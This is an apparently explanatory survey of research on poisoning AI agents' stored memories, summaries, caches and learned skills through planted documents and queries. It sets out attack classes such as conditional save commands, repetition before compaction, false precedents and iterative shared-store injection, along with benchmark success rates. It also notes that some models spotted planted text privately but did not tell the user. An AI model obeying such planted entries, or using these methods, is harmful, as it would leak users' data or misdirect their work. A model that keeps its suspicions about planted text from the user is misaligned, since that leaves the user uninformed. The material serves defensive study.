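# Persistent data poisoning through stored intermediate artefacts in multi-step generative pipelines

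## What is a stored intermediate artefact, and what does poisoning one mean?

Many generative AI systems work in several steps, with later steps using the output of earlier ones. A chat assistant may summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary. An image service may save half-finished images so that it can complete similar requests faster. Such a system is a multi-step generative pipeline, and any output that one step saves for a later one is a stored intermediate artefact. Data poisoning, an older term from machine learning security, means planting false or hostile content in data that a system relies on. When the planted content gets into a stored artefact, it can keep influencing outputs long after the webpage or message that carried it is gone.

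In a harmless case, a woman asks her assistant to summarise a conference registration form, which mentions that she eats no meat. The assistant writes the summary and also saves the sentence "the user is vegetarian" to her profile. A week later, in a new conversation, she asks for somewhere to eat near her hotel. The system searches its saved sentences, finds that one and gives it to the language model with her question, and the model recommends suitable restaurants. The model receives only the saved sentence, not the form, which she may have deleted. By then, it is usually impossible to tell whether the sentence came from her or from a file that somebody sent her. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) finds no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where saved entries came from.

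### What pipelines save

The vegetarian sentence belongs to a stored profile, a set of saved statements about a user's facts, preferences or instructions. Pipelines save many other things too, and describing them requires a few terms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, with similar items having embeddings that lie close together. A semantic cache stores past answers and reuses one when a new query's embedding is close enough to an old query's. Compaction replaces a long interaction history with a shorter summary. An agent is a language model that can operate software tools such as email or a browser.

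| Artefact | What writes it | What reads it later | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored profile | The assistant's own model, or a separate memory manager | The model that answers the same user | Across conversations, until someone deletes or replaces the entry |
| Summary | A model, when the history grows too long or the session ends | The model that continues the work | For the rest of the task, or indefinitely if the system files it in long-term memory |
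| Embedding | An embedding model | A search step that compares it with a new query | As long as the item stays in the index |
| Cached answer | The service, after answering one request | Anyone whose later request comes close enough | Until the cache drops it |
| Learned procedure | An agent, after finishing a task | The same agent, when a similar task comes up | Across sessions; some agents revise it after each use |
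| Synthetic dataset | A model that generates examples | A training or testing run | As long as the file exists, and in the trained model after that |
| Intermediate image | An image model, partway through a picture | The image model, on a similar request | Until the cache drops it |

An artefact produced by one user's request can be reused for another user. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) examines services that save a picture at an early stage of generation and resume from there when another user sends a similar prompt. In a replay of real prompts, entries stayed in the cache for more than 44 hours, and a logo planted in one could appear in the pictures of other users who had not asked for it.

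Artefacts also differ in how directly they affect what the system does next. A false fact in a profile is one of several things the model considers when it writes its answer. A learned procedure is a list of steps that the agent loads and carries out, so Dash and colleagues rate corrupting one as more damaging.

### The store in two equations

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of assistants that save false facts about their users, describe the whole process in two lines:

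M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The first line covers the conversation in which the assistant saves something. M is the store before the conversation and M′ is the store afterwards. U is the user's input, which consists of the request (summarise this) and anything attached to it (the form). W is the writer, the component that takes the input and the existing store and produces new entries. The union sign ∪ means that the new entries are added to the old ones.

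The second line covers the later conversation, where U′ is the new input. The retriever R picks out entries from the store that are relevant to U′, and the language model G generates the answer y from U′ and those entries. The form is part of U, which does not appear in the second line, so the form can affect y only through M′.

W and R differ between systems. In ChatGPT, the model calls a save function, so W is part of the assistant. In Mem0, an open-source memory system, W is a memory manager outside the assistant that processes the conversation and selects what to keep. R may compare embeddings, use a second model to select entries, or return the entire store every time.

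The union sign is a simplification because it only adds entries, while real stores also merge, link and overwrite them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares five memory systems, therefore allows the new state to be any function of the old state and the session just finished. Merging matters for poisoning because it can fold planted content into an entry that was sound before.

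### Three gates

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the registration form claiming that the user always books through a certain travel site. For that line to do harm later, W must save it, R must retrieve it when the user plans a trip, and G must act on it. The attack fails if the model never stores the line, if the line is stored but never retrieved, or if the model sees it and recommends another site anyway.

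Each gate has a rate. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the poisoned content. The retrieval rate is the share of stored poisoned entries that a later session recalls, and the use rate is the share of recalled ones that change the output or action as the attacker intended. End-to-end success, the share of attempts that get through all three, is then a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(recalled, given written) × P(used, given written and recalled)

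Suppose an attacker plants a false preference in 100 documents, and assistants store 80 of them. Later sessions recall 40 of those 80, and 20 of the 40 change an answer. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%, but someone who quoted only the storage rate could call the attack 80% successful.

The product describes a single later session, but a stored entry can take effect in any of several. In the same invented case, a stored entry has a 0.25 chance of taking effect in any one session. If five sessions were independent, the chance of at least one effect would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76, and multiplying by the write rate gives roughly 0.61. Assuming independence probably overstates the chance, since an entry that one travel question fails to retrieve may well be missed by the next. Still, Yang and colleagues have good reason to report both the share of runs in which the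 attacker's aim is achieved at least once after the poisoning and the share of all later tasks on which it is achieved.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those led to a harmful consequence that the researchers could verify. The second figure covers retrieval and use together. The full chain, from persistence to verified harm, succeeded in 50.3% of all cases. The later tasks contained cues meant to bring up the poisoned entry, so this rate applies to tasks on the relevant subject and would be far too high for an ordinary mix of tasks.

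Each rate in the formula is conditional, as the word "given" indicates. Rates from separate tests cannot safely be multiplied, because each gate receives only what the previous one let through, in whatever form that gate left it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured the effect across four attack methods and four memory systems. When they put the original poisoned text straight into the store, later queries retrieved it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after the system's own writer had processed it. Tests that use hand-placed entries are therefore likely to overestimate retrieval. Wording adjusted to make retrieval more likely also reduced the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%.

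Rewriting does not always weaken the poison. In an example from *MemSecBench*, a supplier's PDF contains a planted payment instruction that is valid until June 30. When the agent summarises the PDF into memory, it keeps the payment details but omits the date, so the entry looks like a standing rule. In mid-July the agent recalls the entry and pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

### Two neighbouring attacks

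Prompt injection is the attack most similar to poisoning a stored artefact. In its indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a webpage, and a model that processes the page follows them. In the usual single-session version, the instructions must be in the model's context every time they take effect. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference and asks for outgoing invoices to be forwarded to a stranger. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the request as a preference may leak every invoice from then on, with no further effort by the attacker. Attackers often use indirect prompt injection to get the poison stored, but a plausible false statement with no instruction in it may also be stored because it looks worth keeping.

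Poisoning training data corrupts the examples a model learns from, and so changes its weights, the numbers set by training. Poisoning a stored artefact usually leaves the weights unchanged. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that stored records influence an agent only while it is running, as examples placed in its input. Deleting a poisoned record should therefore end its influence, at least if nothing else has copied it, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. Synthetic datasets are an exception because they are stored artefacts used for training, so poison in them does end up in the weights.

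### The usual attacker

Most of the 2026 studies assume an attacker who controls outside content and very little else. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, the attacker can alter a document, webpage, email or code repository that the user will pass to the assistant. The attacker cannot read or edit the store, does not know the system's instructions or retrieval method, and takes no part in the later conversation. Dash and colleagues add that the attacker cannot pose as the user. Zang and colleagues let the attacker know the general subject of the future question, such as medicine or finance, but not its wording.

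Other studies assume the attacker has more access. Dong and colleagues make the attacker an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all its users share, so records from one person's queries can serve as examples for another's. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores, which they treat as a stronger threat than the one they study. Success rates measured with shared stores do not carry over to unshared ones, or vice versa, and neither set applies to an attacker who can write to the store directly, as the earliest research assumed.

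### Origins in 2024

The first of two early papers studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of texts and gives a language model the best matches along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five malicious texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million and obtained the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the questions in one dataset. The paper argued that a malicious text must meet two conditions, which correspond to the second and third gates: the search must return it, and the model must give the wanted answer after reading it. The paper took the first gate as passed, since its threat model allowed the attacker to insert texts, for example by editing Wikipedia.

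*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents that look up records of past tasks. The attacker could add a few records to the store and knew the embedding model. The agent retrieved the poisoned records when a later request contained a particular trigger phrase, and handled requests without the phrase much as before. The need for a trigger limits the threat considerably, because somebody has to get the phrase into the victim's request.

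Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later work has questioned how practical the attacks were. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the search returns more poisoned texts than correct ones, which would explain why it needed several poisoned texts per question. Dong and colleagues objected to AgentPoison's assumption of direct access and showed that an attacker could do without it, though their attack assumes a shared memory.

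### What "attack success rate" counts

Nearly all of these papers report an attack success rate, but they use the term for different gates. Yang and colleagues note that in ordinary prompt-injection research, the rate covers only the session in which the injection happens, so it doesn't measure persistence.

| Source | Term in the source | What it counts | Gates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Attempts after which the store holds the attacker's instruction | Write |
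| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Stored instructions that show in a later response | Retrieval and use |
| Zou and colleagues | Attack success rate | Target questions that get the attacker's answer, with the poison already in the collection | Retrieval and use |
| Dong and colleagues | Attack success rate | Victims' later queries that get the attacker's reasoning, whether or not every injection worked | All three |
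| *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues | End-to-end attack success rate | Cases that pass every check from writing to consequence | All three |

*AgentPoison* reports three attack success rates, which average 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the agent's action once retrieval has succeeded, and 62.6% for the final effect on the world. The first two multiply to 48%, well below the third, so the three cannot be successive gates in the sense above. A likely reason is that the retrieval rate counts only cases in which every retrieved record was poisoned, while a mixture of poisoned and clean records may be enough to cause the harm.

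An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on whether success means writing an entry or affecting a later session. On MPBench, a benchmark they built, Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 34.25% for the open-source agent OpenClaw, but this measures only how often entries were written. On average, 17.40% of the written entries affected a later session. Multiplying the two figures for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5%.

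## How does poisoned content get into a store?

The usual attacker cannot write to an agent's memory directly, so the agent has to make the entry itself, through a mechanism its developers built for saving useful information. Dash and colleagues describe four such mechanisms, which they call write channels. The channels differ in what triggers the write and who decides what the entry contains.

### Four write channels

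The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. For example, a user asks the agent to remember that she flies from Leeds, and the agent saves the statement more or less as given. The instruction both triggers the write and supplies the content, so whoever wrote it, normally the user, controls the entry. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any page it has opened as one sequence, and nothing in the structure of that sequence marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. A save command on a webpage can therefore work as well as one from the user.

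Many agents also save things without being asked, under a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types). Any content the model encounters during a task can trigger a write if the model judges that it meets the policy. These policies are vague. OpenClaw's prompt, in the version that Dash and colleagues examined, told the agent to save relevant or important information. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a guide to its HERMES agent, is more specific but still broad, listing preferences, facts about the machine the agent runs on, corrections, project conventions and completed work as things to save. An attacker can therefore plant a false statement without giving a command, by making it look like a useful fact, especially since models cannot reliably tell which of several sources in their context a statement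 came from.

Compaction, the third channel, starts when the context is nearly full or the session ends. The compaction prompt and the summarising model determine what goes into the summary. Dash and colleagues find that these prompts typically contain no instruction to separate trusted from untrusted material, so a planted claim can enter the summary alongside the user's own words and lose its source label. An attacker can also influence the timing, because a document of the right length can use up enough context to trigger compaction while the planted text is still in view. Before OpenClaw summarises a conversation, it runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save important context to its memory files.

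In the last channel, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which HERMES stores as a "skill". According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent usually does this when it has worked out a multi-step workflow worth repeating, found a working path after errors, or had its approach corrected by the user. The agent decides what the procedure should contain. According to Dash and colleagues, nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it, so a step that an attacker slipped into the task is saved along with the legitimate ones.

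The attacker controls the wording of an entry only through the explicit instruction. In the other three channels, the model determines what to save, so the attacker can only influence the entry. Dash and colleagues also found that agents typically have no check between deciding to save an entry and saving it. HERMES does have one, according to Nous Research's documentation. It scans memory entries for signs of prompt injection or credential theft and blocks those that match. A false statement in ordinary prose would probably pass such a scan. HERMES can also hold every write until the user approves it, but this setting is off by default.

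### Six kinds of planted content

The most direct method is explicit command insertion. For example, an attacker who wants an agent to stop using two-factor authentication might place an instruction on a webpage to remember that the user prefers to skip it. The agent reads the page and saves this as a user preference.

Conditional command insertion delays the write to memory until the user replies. A document tells the agent to save an exemption from the check if the user answers yes. The agent describes the document and asks the user an ordinary question. When the user says yes, the agent saves the exemption, although the user agreed only to what the question asked.

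In Dash and colleagues' third class, salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker makes the same claim at least three times in different words, spread across the sections of a document so that no single instance stands out. When the agent compacts its history, the summarising model treats the repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the claim.

In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker states a falsehood once, in a neutral tone, and relies on the agent to save it under its standing policy. The falsehood may be about the world or about the user. For example, the attacker might write in a network guide that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain site, or mention in an email that the user needs login checks turned off on managed devices.

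In false precedent insertion, the attacker writes a log of a task that never took place, using the agent's own format for records of past experience. The log describes the task, the approach and a successful outcome, and one step fetches a configuration file from the attacker's server. When a similar task comes up, the agent may copy the approach. Skill-procedure insertion can start from almost the same log, but the agent turns it into a skill and later loads that skill as instructions.

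Dash and colleagues divide the six classes by signal strength, counting explicit commands, conditional commands and repetition as strong, and false facts, false precedents and poisoned procedures as weak. A strong-signal payload contains something a filter could recognise in the raw text, such as a command to save or a condition attached to the user's reply. A weak-signal payload reads like a legitimate fact or record, and only someone who knows the truth could say what is wrong with it, so injection detectors miss more of these. Repetition fits the strong category loosely, since the paper's templates include versions that pass as policy lines or footnotes, or blend into the surrounding prose.

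### What MPBench measured

MPBench contains 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote them from templates. They cover seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing, calendars and running scripts. Each case takes two sessions. In the first, the agent carries out a task that involves the planted content, and a second language model then searches the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it finds one, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judging model decides whether the response reflects the planted instruction. Dash and colleagues ran the benchmark on OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for both.

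The table gives their results as percentages. "Written" is the write rate, and "acts" is the share of written entries that influenced the later session. "Both" is the product of the two.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acts | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: written | HERMES: acts | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command (strong) | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
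| Conditional command (strong) | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction (strong) | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact (weak) | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent (weak) | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Poisoned procedure (weak) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

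OpenClaw has no figures for poisoned procedures because it does not automatically turn tasks into skills. Excluding poisoned procedures from HERMES's averages hardly changes them.

The two agents ran on the same model, so the gap between them has to come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely. It writes plausible false facts at nearly eight times OpenClaw's rate, and these entries depend most on a generous saving policy. HERMES also has a small memory that it rewrites often. Dash and colleagues point to its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which planted text can easily reach. Nous Research's documentation instead describes that number as the maximum size of the agent's notes file. When a new entry would exceed it, the save fails and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries before it tries again.

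The difference in later influence has a simpler cause, which is how each system loads memories. HERMES copies its whole memory file into the system prompt at the start of every session, and that copy stays fixed until the session ends. A poisoned entry therefore has no effect on the rest of the session that produced it, but the model sees it in every later session, whatever the user asks. Because the entry does not have to be retrieved, the 64.70% is in effect a use rate. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, recalls memories only when the agent decides to call a search tool, so a poisoned entry can sit in the store unread.

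That may no longer be true of OpenClaw in general. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent's long-term memory file loads at the start of a session, and today's and yesterday's notes load when the user begins a new one. The tested version may have worked differently, or the poisoned entries may have gone into files that do not load automatically. In either case, the 17.40% figure is a poor guide to an OpenClaw installation that loads the poisoned file every time.

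On OpenClaw, the agent saves conditional commands far more often than explicit ones, but the two attacks have similar end-to-end success rates. Out of 1,000 conditional commands, the agent would save about 679, and about 94 of those would influence the later session. Out of 1,000 explicit commands, it would save only about 183, but about 81 of those would influence the later session.

Dash and colleagues don't explain why so few of the saved conditional commands take effect on OpenClaw. The likeliest explanation is that the agent rarely looked them up. On HERMES, where the agent used the same model but didn't need to search for saved entries, conditional commands influenced 92.76% of later sessions once saved, so the model evidently acts on such entries when it sees them. The high write rate may come from the user's "yes", which arrives through the user's own channel and could pass for permission,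 though the experiment doesn't test this.

On HERMES, strong-signal and weak-signal payloads got into memory about equally often, at averages of 68% and 65%. Once stored, strong-signal entries influenced 83% of later sessions on average, compared with 46% for weak-signal entries. One possible reason is that a stored command specifies an action, whereas the model has to draw its own conclusion from a stored fact. Dash and colleagues conclude that weak-signal attacks are nearly as effective on HERMES, which is true of getting into memory but not of influencing later sessions.

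These results are better evidence of how the two memory designs differ than of how often an attack would succeed elsewhere. They come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and others may be more or less likely to save and obey planted text. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark supplied the planted content in a labelled block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The warning could make the model more cautious than it would be in practice, while the direct delivery guarantees that it receives the payload, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The follow-up questions were also always about the subject of the poisoned entry, which matters most for an agent that has to search its memory.

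### Procedures that reinforce themselves

A false fact in memory stays the same until something rewrites it, whereas the HERMES agent is designed to revise its skills from experience. After a turn, a background review of the conversation can update a skill, by default without asking the user. Dash and colleagues argue that this process can entrench a poisoned step.

In the example of the false log with the configuration file, the agent reads the log as a successful way to set up a data pipeline and writes a skill that includes the download from the attacker's server. The next time the user wants a pipeline, the agent loads the skill and downloads the file. The steps run without error, since the attacker has every reason to keep the server running and supply a file that works. The review treats steps that ran without error as validated, so it keeps the download and builds improvements around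 it that make the skill more reliable and useful. After a few revisions, later steps may read settings from the downloaded file, and deleting the download would then break the procedure.

The weakness is that the agent relies on whether a step ran without error, which is evidence that the step works but not that the user would have approved it. HERMES's conventions for writing skills may make the problem harder to spot. They call for general rules without dates, quoted conversation or accounts of particular incidents, which keeps the files short but also removes clues to where a step came from.

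A skill can also affect tasks beyond the one that produced it, because the agent loads it for any later task that matches its description. The benchmark figures fit Dash and colleagues' view that procedures are a high-impact target. HERMES saved false precedents more often than poisoned procedures (73.33% against 58.33%), but the procedures were more likely to take effect once saved (61.67% against 35.45%), so a larger share of them took effect overall. The two classes used different test cases, so the comparison is rough.

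The benchmark has one follow-up session per case, so it does not show what happens to a poisoned skill over many revisions. The claim that self-improvement amplifies the poison is plausible, but it is inferred from how the system works. Self-improvement could also remove a bad step. If the attacker's server went offline, the download would fail, and the agent would have a reason to find another way.

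### Poisoning a shared store with ordinary queries

Some agents save each completed query without judging whether it is worth keeping. Each record contains the question and the agent's reasoning, and the agent retrieves the records with the most similar questions as worked examples for the next query. Dong and colleagues built their attack, MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), for agents of this kind whose users all share one store. Two of the three agents they tested stored every completed query. The third, a shopping agent, stored only queries that had turned out well according to the user's feedback, which in an attack comes from the attacker.

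In the main example, the attacker wants the agent to answer every question about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker can't write the faulty reasoning into the store, so they have to get the agent to produce it. They ask an ordinary question about patient A and append a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent accepts this, and its reasoning begins with a "bridging step" that leads from A to B. The agent then stores the question and the reasoning together.

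That record is not yet much use to the attacker, because the agent finds examples by comparing questions, and a question with a strange note attached does not look much like one a doctor would ask. The attacker therefore repeats the process, shortening the note each time. The agent now retrieves the earlier poisoned records as examples, so it needs less and less prompting to reproduce the bridging step. Eventually the store contains an ordinary question about patient A, with no note, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record and may follow it.

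Dong and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on medical databases, a simulated web shop and multiple-choice questions. For each victim-target pair, they sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed with 30 or 50 unrelated queries from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of the victims' later queries produced the faulty reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patients in MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. Accuracy on questions that did not involve the victim changed by at most two percentage points on the medical and shopping tasks, so other users would have had little reason to suspect anything. On the multiple-choice questions, it fell by ten points.

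Legitimate records can make poisoning less effective. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 and kept the number of attack queries unchanged, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell much less on eICU, a database of intensive-care records where the attack swapped medications (from 95.6% to 88.9%), and hardly at all in the web shop. They say the large drop on MIMIC-III is probably because its questions are short and similar across patients, so the search often returns records about other patients. An earlier attack on the same store, aimed at a different patient, also reduced the success rate of a new one from 50% to 30%.

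A later attack, *MemIncept* (2026), is designed to work without the suspicious note. It uses queries that look harmless individually but are chosen to work together to lead the agent to the outcome the attacker wants.

### The re-test on health records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues questioned whether MINJA would work outside idealised conditions. They attacked a health-record agent running on two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 different wordings of the attacker's note. When the store started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama, close to what Dong and colleagues had found for patients in MIMIC-III. When the store already held six correct records, four on general medical questions and two about the victim, the success rate fell to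 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama.

The attack failed at different points in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful injections dropped from 100% to 26.67%, so the correct records mostly kept the poison out. With Llama, almost every injection still succeeded, but the model answered the later, clean question correctly. Sending four attack queries instead of two made little difference. Retrieving ten records for each question instead of three raised the attack's success to 38% and 27.27%. Six correct records and four poisoned ones make ten, so the search may well have returned the entire store. The attack still failed more often than not, presumably because the retrieved records also included correct examples.

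The re-test shows that a few correct records can defeat the attack, but the experiment is narrow. All 50 wordings concerned the same two patients and one question, about the length of an intensive-care stay. The attacker sent two to four queries, while Dong and colleagues' attacker sent fifteen. The agent also compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings, which may rank the records differently.

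The original conditions were somewhat less artificial than the criticism suggests. Dong and colleagues' stores filled up with other users' queries during the attack, but none of those queries mentioned the victim. Sunil and colleagues added two that did, which probably explains why their results differed, although they did not test the unrelated records separately. They also argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. The total may matter less than they suppose, because the poisoned records compete only with correct records that resemble the victim's question, and there may be none for a newly admitted patient.

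## How does a false entry in a stored profile affect later sessions?

A false entry in a stored profile matters only if it changes what the assistant later does for the one person the profile describes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by planting false memories through documents and then starting new conversations without those documents. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because an entry can go unused through many conversations until a question brings it up.

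### Getting the false entry saved

The researchers made 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory for the assistant to save. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, patents, emails, computer code and company earnings calls. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant says, which the study calls a behaviour goal. Examples are that the user prefers Pepsi, supports a flat tax or has type 2 diabetes. The other 200 had action goals, which were meant to change what an agent does with its tools. One would have it copy every backup to an outside storage address, and another would raise the number of failed logins needed to set off a security alarm from 5 to 50.

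In each test, the user asked an ordinary question about a document that contained the attacker's hidden text. The hidden text followed a single template that could carry any false memory. To find the template, the researchers had one language model propose wordings and review the failures, while a smaller model stood in for the victim. They then chose among 30 candidates by trying them on two Claude models that were not among the six they later tested. They developed the template using only behaviour goals, which may be one reason action goals were harder to plant.

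The study appeared in May 2026 and tested the attack on each of the six models, all current at the time, under two arrangements. In one, the assistant saved its own memories. In the other, a separate memory manager with instructions adapted from Mem0 saved them. This manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim could reach it only if the assistant repeated the claim.

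The table gives the write rates as percentages, with no added defences. A language model checked that each saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

| Model | Behaviour goals: assistant saves | Behaviour goals: manager saves | Action goals: assistant saves | Action goals: manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
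| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

A separate manager lowers the rate for every model, since the attack has to get past two models. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek, however, because an appendix gives 82.2% instead of 96.2% for behaviour goals, which would make the manager slightly worse than no manager. How much a manager helps depends on the model used. When the researchers passed the same conversations to five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The table's results come from Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a more selective manager would probably have produced lower figures.

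The software around the assistant also matters. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each company's product as closely as they could, partly from leaked system prompts. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in the setup modelled on ChatGPT, but saved less when they gave it the prompts and document format of Claude or Gemini. Sonnet 4.6 continued to resist action goals fairly well in more permissive setups, so they suggested that its safety training was responsible.

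Sonnet 4.6 was also much more likely to tell the user about the attempt. When it saved nothing, it openly refused the planted request in 42% of cases with behaviour goals and 61% of cases with action goals. The other models did so in at most 15% of such cases and usually just answered the question. In examples from tests with a defence switched on, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 identified the planted text as suspicious in their private reasoning but didn't mention it in their replies. The user would have no reason to stop trusting the document or to avoid giving it to another assistant.

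### Relevance decides what happens next

For the later sessions, the researchers took 400 of the false memories and paired each with a new task. Half the tasks concerned the same subject as the false memory without revealing it, and half were unrelated. They tested behaviour goals in conversations of three to six turns, and action goals in a simulated OpenClaw workspace that contained files to work on and a memory file with the false entry among genuine ones.

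For these tests, the researchers directly asked each model to remember each false statement and used the model's own paraphrase as the entry. They did not rely on the entries the attack had written because Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few action goals for those to show much. When a model refused, as Sonnet 4.6 did for 43.5% of the action goals, they used the wording from a more compliant model. The results therefore show what a model does with a false entry once it is in the profile, including entries that the same model would have declined to save.

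In the main retrieval test, a small language model read the stored entries and picked those that seemed useful for the current request. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages among the six assistants.

| Measure | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goals: retrieved | 90–95 | 3–8 |
| Behaviour goals: used once in context | 42–85 | 0–6 |
| Action goals: retrieved | 94–98 | 13–18 |
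| Action goals: used once in context | 60–89 | 6–17 |

Relevance affects both whether the system retrieves the false entry and whether the model uses it once it is in context. The researchers measured use with the entry already in the model's context, so failed retrieval cannot explain why the rate for behaviour goals drops to 6% or less on unrelated tasks. If a product loads the whole profile every time, as ChatGPT does according to the study, the model always receives the false entry but usually won't use it.

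Pulipaka and colleagues argue that a model uses a false entry when the entry resembles useful background, such as a preference or a constraint. Suppose a profile wrongly says the user has diabetes, and she asks for a week of dinner ideas. The assistant can plan meals around the condition and still appear to be answering her request, and it may even seem thoughtful. If she asks for help with French verbs, the entry has no obvious relevance. A model that ignored relevant entries would be safer but would lose most of the benefit of having a profile.

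The effect also depends somewhat on the kind of false statement. On average across the six models and both related and unrelated conversations, invented personal details influenced 40.0% of conversations and brand promotion 41.5%, compared with 28.0% for entries that attributed a political belief to the user. DeepSeek V4-Pro used the false entry in 45.5% of all conversations, and in 38.0% the judging model rated the effect on the answer as strong. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%.

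The behaviour figures are probably somewhat too high, because the judge looked for answers that reflected the false entry, and some answers would have done so without it. For example, one planted entry says that the user favours KitchenAid stand mixers, which an assistant might well recommend to somebody with an empty profile. The use rates do not subtract such coincidences. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately well with people's ratings on behaviour goals, compared with 97.5% agreement on action goals. The action figures are also more trustworthy because few agents would send a user's files to an unfamiliar server without being told to.

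### Where relevance gives less protection

The researchers also tested retrieval by embeddings, with stores of 40 to 60 entries. When the search returned the five closest entries, it included the false one for 3–6% of unrelated conversations with behaviour goals. When it returned fifteen, the figure rose to 34–44%. The search had no minimum similarity threshold, so it returned fifteen entries even if nothing in the store was closely related to the question.

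For action goals, the search returned the false entry 98–99% of the time on unrelated tasks, even when it could return only five entries. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between requests to an agent and instructions about how to do work. The contents of the store probably contributed too, because the genuine entries came from a general collection of user memories and the false one may have been among the few that sounded like office work. A profile full of real work preferences would have more entries competing with it for those five places.

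Once a false entry is in context, its use rate of 6–17% on unrelated tasks adds up over the many jobs an agent may handle in a day.

Entries meant to send private data to an outsider were among the hardest to get saved, but once in the profile, they were the most likely to take effect in every model, from 44.4% of tasks for Sonnet 4.6 to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting related and unrelated tasks together. This may be because an order to upload files looks suspicious in the middle of a patent but fairly normal in a list of the user's working habits. If so, a model's caution when saving an entry is a poor guide to its caution later. The type of work mattered even more than the attacker's goal. Agents carried out or attempted the planted action in 90% of server administration tasks but only 9.3% of social media tasks, presumably because administrators routinely ask for the kinds of system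 changes an attacker wants.

### The whole chain, multiplied and measured

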